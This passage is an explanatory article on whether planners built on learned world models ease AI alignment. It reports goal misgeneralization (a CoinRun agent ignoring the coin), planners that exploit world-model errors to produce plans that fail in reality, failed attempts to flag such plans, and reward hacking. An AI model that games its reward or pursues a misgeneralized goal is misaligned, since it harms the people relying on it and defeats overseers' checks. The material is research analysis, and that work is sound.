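# Do explicit planners over learned world models solve the alignment problem or move it?

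## What is learned and what is written by hand

A planning system chooses its actions by predicting where several courses of action would lead and taking the one with the best predicted outcome. Chess programs have worked this way for decades, using the rules of chess to predict what each move does. A robot that has to cross a kitchen has no such rules, so researchers train a neural network, called a world model, on recorded experience to predict the next state from the current state and an action. People can still write the rest by hand as ordinary software. This includes the explicit planner, which searches for and compares courses of action, and the objective, which is the cost or reward function the planner uses to score each predicted outcome.

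This division matters to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Supporters of planning systems argue that people can read, check and change a goal written in code. Critics answer that the code only scores predictions, and that a system with wrong predictions will act badly even if its goal is good. Who is right about a given system depends on which parts are learned and which are written by a programmer, and this varies a good deal among systems with the same name.

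### The parts of a planner

A camera image holds far more detail than a planner needs. An encoder, usually also a neural network, reduces the image to a latent state, a list of numbers that represents the situation. The world model takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. The planner can feed each prediction back into the model with the next action to predict the result of a sequence of actions without carrying them out.

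*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra et al., 2025) uses a simple version of the design, in which the user supplies a picture of the desired result. The system encodes the picture, and the objective is the squared distance between that latent state and the one the world model predicts at the end of the plan. This objective is written by hand in one line of code, not trained, and the user can change the goal by supplying a new picture. But the distance is computed in the latent space of a trained encoder, so what it measures depends on what the encoder learned to represent.

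No planner can look ahead forever. The number of steps it does look ahead is its horizon, and many systems add a value function at that point, a learned estimate of how well things will go from there on. The score of a plan then has two terms:

$$J(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1})=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,c(\hat z_t,a_t)\;+\;\gamma^H\,\hat V(\hat z_H),\qquad \hat z_{t+1}=f(\hat z_t,a_t)$$

Here *f* is the world model, *c* the cost of a single step, *H* the horizon, and γ a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later costs count for less. The hats mark predictions. The sum adds up the predicted costs within the horizon, and V̂ estimates all the cost that comes after it. The planner looks for the action sequence with the lowest *J*. (In the picture-goal design the sum is empty and the written distance takes the place of V̂.)

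Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, use the same formula with rewards in place of costs. Their system, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts among the strongest planning agents for continuous control of the mid-2020s, handles 104 simulated control tasks with the same settings. They include the second term because a planner that stops at the horizon finds plans that are best only locally in time. The value function also reduces the planner's reliance on the world model, whose errors accumulate over long predictions. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) presents the system's predecessor, whose planner starts training with a horizon of one step and lengthens it gradually, because the model's early errors would otherwise dominate the planning. Lengthening the horizon makes the plan depend more on the world model and less on the value function, but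 the plan always depends on at least one of them unless a programmer can supply one exactly.

The last part is the policy prior, a learned guess at which actions look promising. It saves time by steering the search toward those actions, but the search may then never try some plans, and so cannot choose them.

### How the search chooses

For actions that vary continuously, such as the force on a robot's joint, a common planning method is the cross-entropy method (CEM). The planner draws a batch of action sequences at random, runs each through the world model, and computes its cost. It then uses the average and spread of the few lowest-cost sequences to draw the next batch. After several rounds the sequences become similar, and the planner returns their average as its plan. Most systems carry out only the first few actions, observe the result, and plan again from there, which is called model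 predictive control. In an experiment by Parthasarathy and colleagues in which a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, replanning raised a CEM planner's success rate from 78% to 92%.

Board games offer a limited list of moves at each turn, and the usual method for them is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible futures from the current position, one branch at a time. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes three stages in each round. The program first moves down the tree, favouring moves that have scored well so far, or that the policy prior rates highly and the program has seldom tried. At the edge of the tree, it adds a new position and estimates its value with the value function. It then uses the result to update the average score of every move along the path. The program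 repeats this 800 times per move in Go and 50 times in Atari games, and the more often it visits a move, the more likely it is to play it.

CEM and MCTS are both short programs that a person can read from end to end. Everything opaque enters through what they consult.

Several well-known designs divide the work between training and programmers. AlphaZero is DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Its successor, MuZero, isn't given the game rules. Dreamer is a family of agents that practise inside their own world model. A language-model scaffold is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to propose, predict or judge steps toward a task.

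| Design | State representation | World model | Objective | Search | Value function | Policy prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-image planner | learned, often frozen | learned | written distance between learned states | written | usually none | usually none |
| AlphaZero type | written (the board) | written (the rules) | written (win, draw, loss) | written | learned | learned |
| MuZero | learned | learned | score from the game, predicted by a learned part during search | written | learned | learned |
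| Dreamer | learned | learned | reward from the task, predicted by a learned part | none when acting | learned | learned, and it acts by itself |
| Language-model scaffold | text | the language model, or a written simulator | a request in words, or a written test | written loop, if any | often the language model as judge | the language model |

The claim that the goal "sits in code" is true of some planners and only loosely true of others. In AlphaZero, code determines who has won. In MuZero, the game also supplies the true score, but only during training; when the program searches, it adds up rewards that a network predicts. TD-MPC2 does the same, and Hansen and colleagues list its reward function among its learned parts. To give such a system a new goal, an engineer has to retrain the reward function or replace it with code.

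Dreamer is the least clear case of an explicit planner. Hansen and colleagues describe its third version as training a policy on sequences that the learned model generates. This happens beforehand, and the agent then acts on the trained policy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), TD-MPC2 combines the planner of classical control with MuZero's practice of training the model to predict values, and it omits the image reconstruction that Dreamer trains on. Training toward values instead of images may help performance, but then no part of the system turns a latent state back into a picture that a person could inspect.

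### The failure the design is meant to prevent

The usual alternative to a planner is an end-to-end policy, a single network that maps observations straight to actions. Engineers produce it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The finished network contains millions of numbers but no line that states a goal. People must infer its goal from its behaviour, and behaviour in training can fit several goals.

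Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations that a trained agent can keep its skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right end, beside a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

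The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points on every training level, and the agent learned the one that was apparently easier to learn. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But a designer has to suspect that the agent might confuse the two goals before knowing which levels to add.

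The training method in that experiment also produced a critic, or value function, which is a network that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues showed it 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates rose sharply near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, yet the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. So two learned parts of one system had acquired different wrong goals from the same correct reward. A planner that used this critic to evaluate states at its horizon would have the critic's error too, even if its search were carefully written by hand.

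Later work changed the training but kept the end-to-end design. The follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023) reported an agent that generalized to the coin after it had also learned from test levels without any reward information. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a related maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. They had GPT-4 examine the agent's runs, name likely confusions and compare pairs of runs in more varied mazes, then trained the agent on a reward based on those preferences. Test scores improved for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could be placed during training, but not for size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. These methods change the network's behavior, but none of them produces a goal that a person can inspect.

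End-to-end policies can also contain world models. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough across a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from its policy. Explicit planners therefore differ from end-to-end policies mainly in having the world model as a separate part, next to an objective that people wrote.

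### The hope, and the charge against it

The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024), the design's best-known advocate, wrote in slides for a talk at Harvard that systems should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning." If the goal is a separate piece of code, an engineer can change it without retraining the system. If a CoinRun planner with a written objective mistook the wall for the coin, the error would be in another part of the system, not in the objective.

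In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested the first half of this hope, that goals can be swapped. They took world models trained on skilled demonstrations of one task and gave the planner another task in the same surroundings. The demonstrations came from Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and the new task was Avoid-T, where it only has to move around while keeping clear of the block. The models did badly, even though every position and movement in Avoid-T is familiar from the demonstrations and only their combinations are new.

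The demonstrations are part of the explanation. An expert who is far from the block nearly always moves toward it, so a network can predict the next image well while ignoring the action. The researchers checked this by holding the state fixed and feeding in different actions. Predictions changed less where the expert's habits had been strongest. Such a network has partly learned what the expert does next instead of what the action does. The expert's old goal therefore shapes the world model's predictions, and changing the objective won't remove it.

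The same experiments also give supporters evidence that separate components make faults easier to locate. Because the encoder is a separate part, Nam and colleagues could remove it and train predictors on the true positions. Planning then held up or improved on Avoid-T and the other tasks without object contact, which suggests that the learned representation was the main problem there. On new tasks that required precise contact, planning still got worse and prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand, so the learned dynamics were also at fault. A single end-to-end network can't be separated this cleanly to test each part.

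The alignment researcher Steve Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that explicit planning only moves the problem. He considers a planner whose cost includes a learned scorer of human wellbeing and whose long-run estimates come from a learned critic. Both have to evaluate situations unlike those in their training data. The search makes this worse, because it selects plans with unusually low predicted cost, whether the prediction is low because the plan is good or because the scorer is wrong about it.

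### One wrong turn with three causes

Suppose a robot has to cross a building and can take a corridor or a wet floor. The corridor has a penalty of 6. The wet floor is shorter and has a penalty of 4, plus 20 if the robot slips. The true probability of slipping is 0.8, so the expected penalty for the wet floor is 4 + 0.8 × 20 = 20, and the robot should take the corridor. At least three different faults would each make it take the wet floor instead.

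The world model may be wrong. If it assigns a slip a probability of 0.05, the wet floor scores 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 5, and the planner chooses it because 5 is lower than the alternative's 6.

The value function may be wrong. Suppose the search stops before the slippery stretch and uses a learned estimate of what follows. The estimate should be 16, but it may be 1 if most floors in the training data were dry, and the total is then 5 again.

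The written objective may also be wrong. If its author forgot to include a penalty for slipping, the total penalty for crossing the wet floor stays at 4 no matter how well the robot predicts the fall.

A robot that walks briskly onto a wet floor and falls may have a bad world model, a bad value function or a bad objective. The fall looks the same in each case, but the repair differs. A bad world model needs training data about wet floors. A bad value function also needs retraining, or a search that runs one step further, provided the world model predicts that step correctly. A bad objective needs another line of code, and better predictions will not fix it.

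A repair in the wrong place can appear to work. If the world model is faulty, an engineer could raise the penalty for slipping above 40, and the robot would switch to the corridor. But it would also avoid a nearly dry floor where the risk is in fact 0.05 and the detour is not worth taking. If the value function is faulty, changing the penalty in the code does nothing until somebody retrains the function, because it was trained with the old penalty. This limits the promise of new goals without retraining, since a value function estimates cost under one particular objective and becomes out of date when that objective changes.

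### When a mistake looks like a goal

Alignment researchers care about the difference between a system that fails at its task and one that succeeds at the wrong task, because the second can do far more damage. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference in *Goal Misgeneralization* with an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it could no longer do the task, and it got stuck near the top of the map and earned roughly nothing. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the partner through the obstacles and collected one penalty after another.

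Their definition requires that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation and that its behaviour fit a goal other than the intended one. They add that the system need not represent any goal internally. Langosco and colleagues give a rougher account, in which capabilities correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals correspond to the reward.

The robot with the wrong slip probability lies between these cases. It can walk down corridors, and it reliably acts as if its objective counted distance and ignored falls, so judged by its behaviour it has the wrong goal. Yet its code sets a penalty of 20 for a fall, and the only error is in its model of how slippery floors are, which makes this a capability failure by the rougher definition. The two judgments can disagree because a planner's readable objective and its behaviour can point to different goals. This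 could hardly happen with a policy that has no readable goal, because behaviour is most of the evidence available.

Search amplifies the effect of the world model's errors, because a planner that picks the lowest predicted cost favors plans whose cost the model underestimates. Imagine a thousand plans that all truly cost 10, and a world model whose cost predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will have a predicted cost of about 6.8. With a million plans, the lowest prediction will be about 5.1, but the true cost will still be 10. Real errors are not independent. A network tends to be wrong about whole regions of situations at once, and a method such as CEM, which draws each new batch of plans around the best of the last one, can settle into such a region. Researchers call it model exploitation when a planner prefers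 a plan because the world model is wrong about it, and they call a plan adversarial when it reaches the goal in prediction but fails in reality. On the block-pushing task, Parthasarathy and colleagues found that a standard world model's error was larger on action sequences produced by a planner than on the expert sequences from its training data.

A planner that exploits its model can therefore look purposeful from outside, because it repeatedly steers toward the same strange kind of situation. Byrnes remarks that what people would call exploiting a flaw in the critic would be a clever solution from the system's point of view. Poor execution and favouring targets that should have been rejected can also share a cause. In agents that set themselves intermediate targets and plan toward them, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces both failures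 partly to false estimates of which targets the agent can reach. Correcting those estimates reduces both.

Three questions about each system are more useful than labels. Which part failed: the representation, the world model, the objective, the search, the value function or the policy prior? Is the failure less frequent or less harmful than an end-to-end policy's would have been? Is it easier to find and repair? A failure can be easier to repair without being less frequent or less harmful. For example, a robot that falls as often as its end-to-end rival is no safer, but if its owners can compare a predicted slip rate of 0.05 with a measured rate of 0.8, they know what to fix. That advantage disappears if measuring the slip rate requires a fall that would do unacceptable harm.

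## Robot planners that aim at a goal image

Failures in simulation do no harm, so researchers can run every plan in a simulator and compare the result with the world model's prediction. They have done this most thoroughly for planners that aim at a goal image. These planners come closest to the pure form of the design because training produces only the encoder and the world model.

### How DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and JEPA-WM plan

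Most of the experiments below use three such systems, all introduced in papers that LeCun co-authored. The oldest is *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Its encoder is DINOv2, a vision network that other researchers had already trained on a very large collection of images, and which Zhou and colleagues left unchanged. DINOv2 divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers, so a latent state holds about 75,000 numbers. Zhou and colleagues then trained a predictor on recordings of images and actions, without rewards or any stated task, to reduce the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the next image.

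The system encodes the current camera image and the goal image as latent states. It then uses the cross-entropy method (CEM) to search for the action sequence whose predicted end state is closest to the goal's latent state. The robot carries out some or all of that plan, takes a new picture, and starts again.

With replanning, DINO-WM reached 96% of goals in Wall, a simple simulation in which an agent must pass through a door into the next room, and 90% in Push-T. When Zhou and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 on the same recordings, also without rewards, it reached none. DINO-WM reached only 34% of goals with block shapes that were missing from its training data.

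*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) trains the encoder and the predictor together from scratch. The system has 15 million parameters, compresses an image to 192 numbers, and plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. Unlike a frozen encoder, a jointly trained one could learn to map every image to the same point, because that makes prediction trivially accurate. Every plan would then be at distance zero from every goal, so the written objective could not rank plans. A second training term prevents this by spreading the latent states out.

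The planner draws 300 action sequences per round and keeps the best 30. It runs 30 rounds in Push-T and 10 in other tasks. Each predicted step covers a block of five actions, and a plan has five blocks. The robot carries out all 25 actions before it plans again.

JEPA-WM is a family of models from Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* The name refers to LeCun's term for models that predict latent states instead of pixels, the joint-embedding predictive architecture. These models also receive the robot's own position. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, give the cost as

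$$c(a)=\lVert \hat z^{\,\text{image}}_H-z^{\,\text{image}}_g\rVert^2+0.1\,\lVert \hat z^{\,\text{body}}_H-z^{\,\text{body}}_g\rVert^2$$

where *a* is the action sequence, *H* the last step of the plan and *g* the goal. An engineer can change the weight of 0.1 without retraining anything.

### More search, worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li used the published models in November 2026 to test the expectation that a planner finds better plans when it searches longer. For Wall, they gave DINO-WM 148 pairs of start and goal. The planner used CEM with 300 samples in each of 30 iterations. After every iteration, they returned the agent to the start and ran the current plan in the simulator. They used the same formula to compute the plan's cost for the end state that the model predicted and for the image that the simulator produced, so any gap between the two costs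 comes from the world model's predictions.

Success rose to 56% after 11 search iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, while the true cost reached its minimum early and then rose. LeWorldModel showed a milder version of this pattern. Its success fell from 68% to 64% in Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% in TwoRoom, another navigation task with a door.

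The cause is the selection effect from the thousand-plan example in the previous section, and Tian and colleagues measured how it grows during a search. They carried out 50 candidate plans from a single iteration and measured what share of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates appeared in their true costs. On Wall, the share fell from 85% at iteration 10 to 44% at iteration 20, so by then the planner was choosing between plans mostly on the basis of the model's errors.

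To compare planners, the researchers defined an adversarial rate. Of the problems that the plan solved at one or more iterations, it is the fraction that the final plan failed to solve. They measured it for thirteen combinations of world model, task and search method. Some used model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages all sampled sequences and gives more weight to those that score better, whereas CEM keeps only the best few. The last two columns give the success of a single plan with and without a repair described below.

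| World model | Task | Search | Solved at some iteration | Lost by the end | Adversarial rate | Final success | With round-trip check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% | 62% | 72% |
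| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% | 92% | 88% |
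| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 92% |

Seven combinations, which together include all three world models and both search methods, lost at least 14% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, so model exploitation is common in these systems but not universal. A planner can have a low loss rate and still be unreliable, because the measure excludes problems that no iteration solved. JEPA-WM lost only 6% in Push-T but still failed a third of the problems.

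Researchers knew of the effect before these systems existed. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a Doom level in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in the model but not in the real game. Making the model's predictions more random made such tricks harder to find. Their agent was a trained policy, but a year later Boney and colleagues reported the same effect in a planner, whose true return fell over its planning iterations while the predicted return stayed high. Tian and colleagues have since counted how often this happens in current latent world models.

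### Bad plans that look ordinary

Tian and colleagues tried to prevent adversarial plans by clipping every sampled action to the range found in the training data. On Wall, this lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% and raised success from 39% to 52%. In TwoRoom, the adversarial rate fell from 7% to 1%, but success also fell, from 77% to 70%. In Cube, where only 3% of the planned actions had been outside the range before clipping, the adversarial rate stayed at 16%. The bad plans in Cube consist of ordinary actions in an order that the model mispredicts, so no limit on single actions can exclude them.

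Another remedy is to flag suspicious plans before the robot acts. The researchers tested several scores on problems the planner had already solved once, to see whether they distinguished later plans that failed from those that still worked. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random failing plan is rated more suspicious than a random working one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example reached 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty measures reached 0.56 and 0.63. Scores based on the actions themselves did slightly better on Wall, at up to 0.63, and no better on Cube.

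These failures follow from how the planner selects plans. It searches thousands of predicted futures for one that ends near the goal, so the prediction it selects looks realistic whether or not the plan works. On Cube, 95% of the failing plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image would be, and on Wall all but one did. The predicted future of a bad plan on these tasks therefore contains almost no sign that the plan is bad. This weakens the hope that readable planners would let a person or a program veto bad plans by inspecting their predicted futures.

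### The wrong positions in the Wall data

Tian and colleagues traced the high rate on Wall to a mistake in the published training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions, which the model also receives. The model learned both rates, so it predicts only half of the actual change in position for each action. The planner found plans that exploit this error by using actions that are too large.

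Correcting the positions and training the model a little further lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 5% and raised success from 39% to 82%. Further training on the uncorrected positions reached only 42% success on a smaller set of 50 problems, so the correction accounts for nearly all of the gain. Correct positions recovered from the images alone, without the simulator, worked equally well.

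Separating the parts helped here, as its supporters say it should. The search and the cost stayed the same, and the repair changed only the data for the model, the one part that was wrong. But the model's error on held-out data had looked normal, because that data contained the same mistake. Somebody found the fault only by carrying out the plans and investigating why they failed, two years after Zhou and colleagues had described the system.

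### Reading the actions back from the prediction

The repair that Tian and colleagues propose does not need the cause of an error. A plan consists of actions, and the model predicts a series of states from them. A second small network, an inverse-dynamics model, estimates from two consecutive states which action led from one to the other. If the model predicts states that the planned actions would not normally produce, this estimate will differ from the plan. The planner adds the mismatch to the cost:

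$$\tilde c(a)=\hat c(a)+\lambda\,r(a),\qquad r(a)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\bigl\lVert g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here *ĉ* is the original predicted cost, *g* is the inverse-dynamics network, and *s(a_t)* is the sum of the five actions in block *t*. In each iteration, the planner rescales λ so that the penalty and the cost vary by comparable amounts across the candidates. The researchers call this method the round-trip check because it goes from actions to predicted states and back.

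The sum matters because one predicted step covers five actions. Moving left then right can end in the same place as moving right then left, so two states can reveal the total but not the individual actions. In TwoRoom, a network that estimated the total explained 96% of the variation in that total, while one that estimated each action did no better than always predicting the average. On Wall, an earlier method that compares single actions raised success to 64%, and using the sum raised it to 76%. The network trains in minutes and adds at most 3.1% to planning time.

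The check only has to penalize the bad plan more than the good one, by a margin larger than the model's error in the bad plan's favor. On Wall, it lowered CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. The largest gain was for MPPI on JEPA-WM, from 56% to 94%. Stopping the search at its best iteration gave only 56% on Wall, and a penalty on disagreement among five world models gave 61%.

In five of the six combinations with a low adversarial rate, where the planner was already sound, success was lower with the check. The largest drop was for JEPA-WM in Push-T, from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues advise against adding the check to such planners. An engineer can use their test to identify which planners need the check, but it requires carrying out plans on perhaps 50 problems first.

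The check is also learned, and the planner now searches for plans with a low mismatch as well as a low distance. Doubling the search to 60 iterations reduced success with the check from 76% to 65% on Wall, but did not reduce it on Cube. A long enough search may find plans that exploit both networks, which could explain the Wall result, but the researchers did not test this.

The world model can also be trained on the planner's own mistakes. Parthasarathy and colleagues ran plans in a simulator, recorded where they actually led, and added these recordings to the training data. For a CEM planner that plans only once, this raised success in Push-T from 78% to 90% but lowered it in PointMaze, a maze task, from 90% to 62%. With replanning, the retrained model reached 96% in PointMaze. This method requires somewhere to run bad plans safely. Their alternative avoids this by adding small worst-case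 disturbances to the existing recordings. It raised single-plan success in Push-T to 94% and left it nearly unchanged in PointMaze, at 88%.

### How much replanning helps

A robot that replans after seeing where it has ended up can correct many of these errors. The usual procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse, and then lets the agent replan. Tian and colleagues found that CEM solved 54% of problems with its first plan under this procedure, and 88% by the end of its second. With the check, the figures were 66% and 89%, so the check made little difference after two plans. In Cube, the check still helped with replanning, raising success from 70% to 81%.

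This is the strongest evidence that adversarial plans matter less in practice than the single-plan results suggest. For a simulated agent on the wrong side of a wall, a bad first plan wastes only time. The 88% success rate includes that agent, and would include it even if the first plan had broken something. In one Cube example, the final plan drops the cube far from its target. The robot can pick up the cube and try again, but it could not do so with a glass that broke when dropped. Whether replanning makes a system safe therefore depends on how much harm the system can do before it next observes its surroundings, and most benchmarks do not record this.

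### Whether the search or the prediction failed

A planner can also fail because it never tried a good plan. To distinguish this from model exploitation, Jia and colleagues used the last image of short stretches of recorded demonstrations as the goal, so that the demonstrated actions were a known solution. After a failure, they computed the planner's own cost for that solution. If it was lower than the cost of every plan logged during the search, the search had missed a plan that the cost would have favoured. Otherwise, the model's predictions had made a bad plan look at least as good as the solution.

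In Push-T, most failures came from the search: 29 of 34 with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM. The opposite was true in Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door. In all 67 of DINO-WM's failures there, the search had tried a plan that the model rated at least as highly as the known solution. Two world models trained on recordings of real robots and tested in a simulated kitchen also failed only in this way.

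The researchers then checked whether the written cost caused the failures in Metaworld. The cost separated successes from failures well when applied to the images the simulator actually reached (AUROC 0.94), but did little better than chance when applied to the model's predictions of those images (0.54). In one case the model predicted an open door, but the door stayed half open. Because the cost and the world model are separate parts, this comparison was enough to show that the error was in the world model and that the objective was sound.

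The distinction also predicts which repairs work. Searching with four times as many samples raised DINO-WM's successes in Push-T from 62 to 70 of 96. In Metaworld, it lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes went from 45 to 43. Ignoring the world model and carrying out the average of the 30 most similar stretches of demonstration worked better there. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, against at most 87 when the model chose among the same stretches. However, the averaging method requires the hand's target position, and it solved 13 tasks without it.

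Jia and colleagues make only modest claims about the practical value of their diagnosis. In every setting they ran, trying the available repairs and comparing success rates led to the same choices as the diagnosis. The diagnosis also explains the choice, but it requires a known solution for each task it examines.

The two studies explain failures on Wall differently. Jia and colleagues attribute 19 of 25 failures to the search, whereas Tian and colleagues find that half of the solved problems are later lost to model error. These results are compatible because CEM's final plan may have a higher predicted cost than a direct path through the door but a lower predicted cost than a clumsier working plan from an earlier iteration. The proportion of failures caused by model error also depends on the quality of the model. When Jia and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of DINO-WM's predictor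 to 6 bits and changed nothing else in Push-T, the share of failures due to bad predictions rose from 22% to 80%.

### When the distance itself misleads

The written objective is to minimize a distance in a learned space, and that distance can be a poor guide even if the predictions are good. AnyGoal, the October 2026 benchmark from Nam and colleagues that includes the Avoid-T task, contains an example. It changes the goals of four familiar tasks in eight ways. In one variant of Push-T, the agent has to push the block away from its usual target and into a corner. Statistical checks confirm that in every variant, as in Avoid-T, only the combinations are rare.

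One variant has the agent follow a triangular route in TwoRoom, although all the demonstrations go through the gap between the rooms. Only the agent's position changes in the images, so the encoder receives no unfamiliar views. The models predicted these routes more accurately than the original ones, but planning got worse, except with the predictors trained on true positions. Nam and colleagues suggest that the learned space distorts the differences between states that matter for planning. If so, the objective could rank plans badly even if a person reading the cost formula found nothing wrong with it.

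Maes and colleagues found a related problem in TwoRoom, where LeWorldModel planned worse than two older systems even though TwoRoom is their simplest task. LeWorldModel's latent state did contain the agent's position, since a simple network could recover it as accurately as from the latent state of one of the older systems. They suspect the fault lies in the predictor or the planning procedure.

Some apparent failures of a world model come from choices in the written part. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, a 2026 workshop paper by Vesessook and Yang at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined planners that look *H* steps ahead but carry out only the first *K* steps before planning again. The usual cost scores the state at step *H*, which the robot may never reach because it replans first. Scoring the state at step *K* instead repaired the results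 in Push-T and TwoRoom, and adding up the cost along the way repaired the results in much of a broader set of tasks. Neither change required retraining the world model.

Changing the timing did not help enough in tasks where the agent first has to move away from its goal. In Vesessook and Yang's version of TwoRoom with a distant door, the agent may start close to the goal with a wall in between, and every step toward the door can increase the distance the planner is trying to reduce. Of the cost functions they tried that combine everything into one number, including some with a learned value function, the best succeeded in 26.5% of trials. Giving the agent intermediate waypoints and a separate controller to reach each one raised success to between 78.8% and 92.7%, although retrieving the most similar recorded example was also a strong competitor. They conclude that the learned representation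 was usable and that the failure came from how the planner used it.

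## How far ahead an inaccurate model can be trusted

Some of the failures in the previous section were avoidable. Correcting the positions in the Wall data, for example, removed most of the adversarial plans. But in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) proved that it is essentially impossible to make an imperfect world model unexploitable when the planner can choose from a rich enough set of policies. They also calculated how far ahead a planner can look before the resulting mistakes can become serious.

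### Rankings that reality reverses

A policy here is any rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, whether a network or a planner computes it. Its value *J* is the average total reward it earns, with later rewards discounted. The world model implies one value for each policy and reality implies another. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

$$J_{\text{model}}(\pi)>J_{\text{model}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{real}}(\pi')>J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

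This definition depends on whether the model ranks the options correctly, even if its predictions are inaccurate. The robot from the first section can take a corridor with a penalty of 6 or a wet floor with an expected penalty of 4 + 20*p*, where *p* is the probability of slipping. The wet floor is better only if *p* is below 0.1. If the model puts *p* at 0.3 when it is really 0.8, the robot still makes the right choice, because it expects a penalty of 10 on the wet floor and takes the corridor. A much smaller error, putting *p* at 0.09 when it is really 0.11, makes the robot choose the wet floor, though this raises its expected penalty by only 0.2.

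The definition copies an earlier one for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the reward is incomplete, but raising it never lowers the true total. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot earns more reward by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although this lowers the true total from 2 to 1.

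An agent that hacks its reward has a faulty measure of what is good, while one that exploits its model has a faulty prediction of what will happen. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a similar distinction among cases of reward hacking. Some agents exploit a flawed score, which is usually remedied by changing the reward, and others exploit bugs in the environment, which are usually remedied by fixing the environment. A planner that exploits its model resembles the second group, with the learned model as the buggy environment.

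### Why nearly every imperfect model is exploitable

Policies can be treated as points in a space, where a small step slightly changes some action probabilities. At each point, the model's value function and the real value function each have a gradient, the direction in which value increases fastest. If the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, every small step that improves one value also improves the other. If they don't, some small step raises the model's value and lowers the real one, and the policies before and after that step are an exploiting pair.

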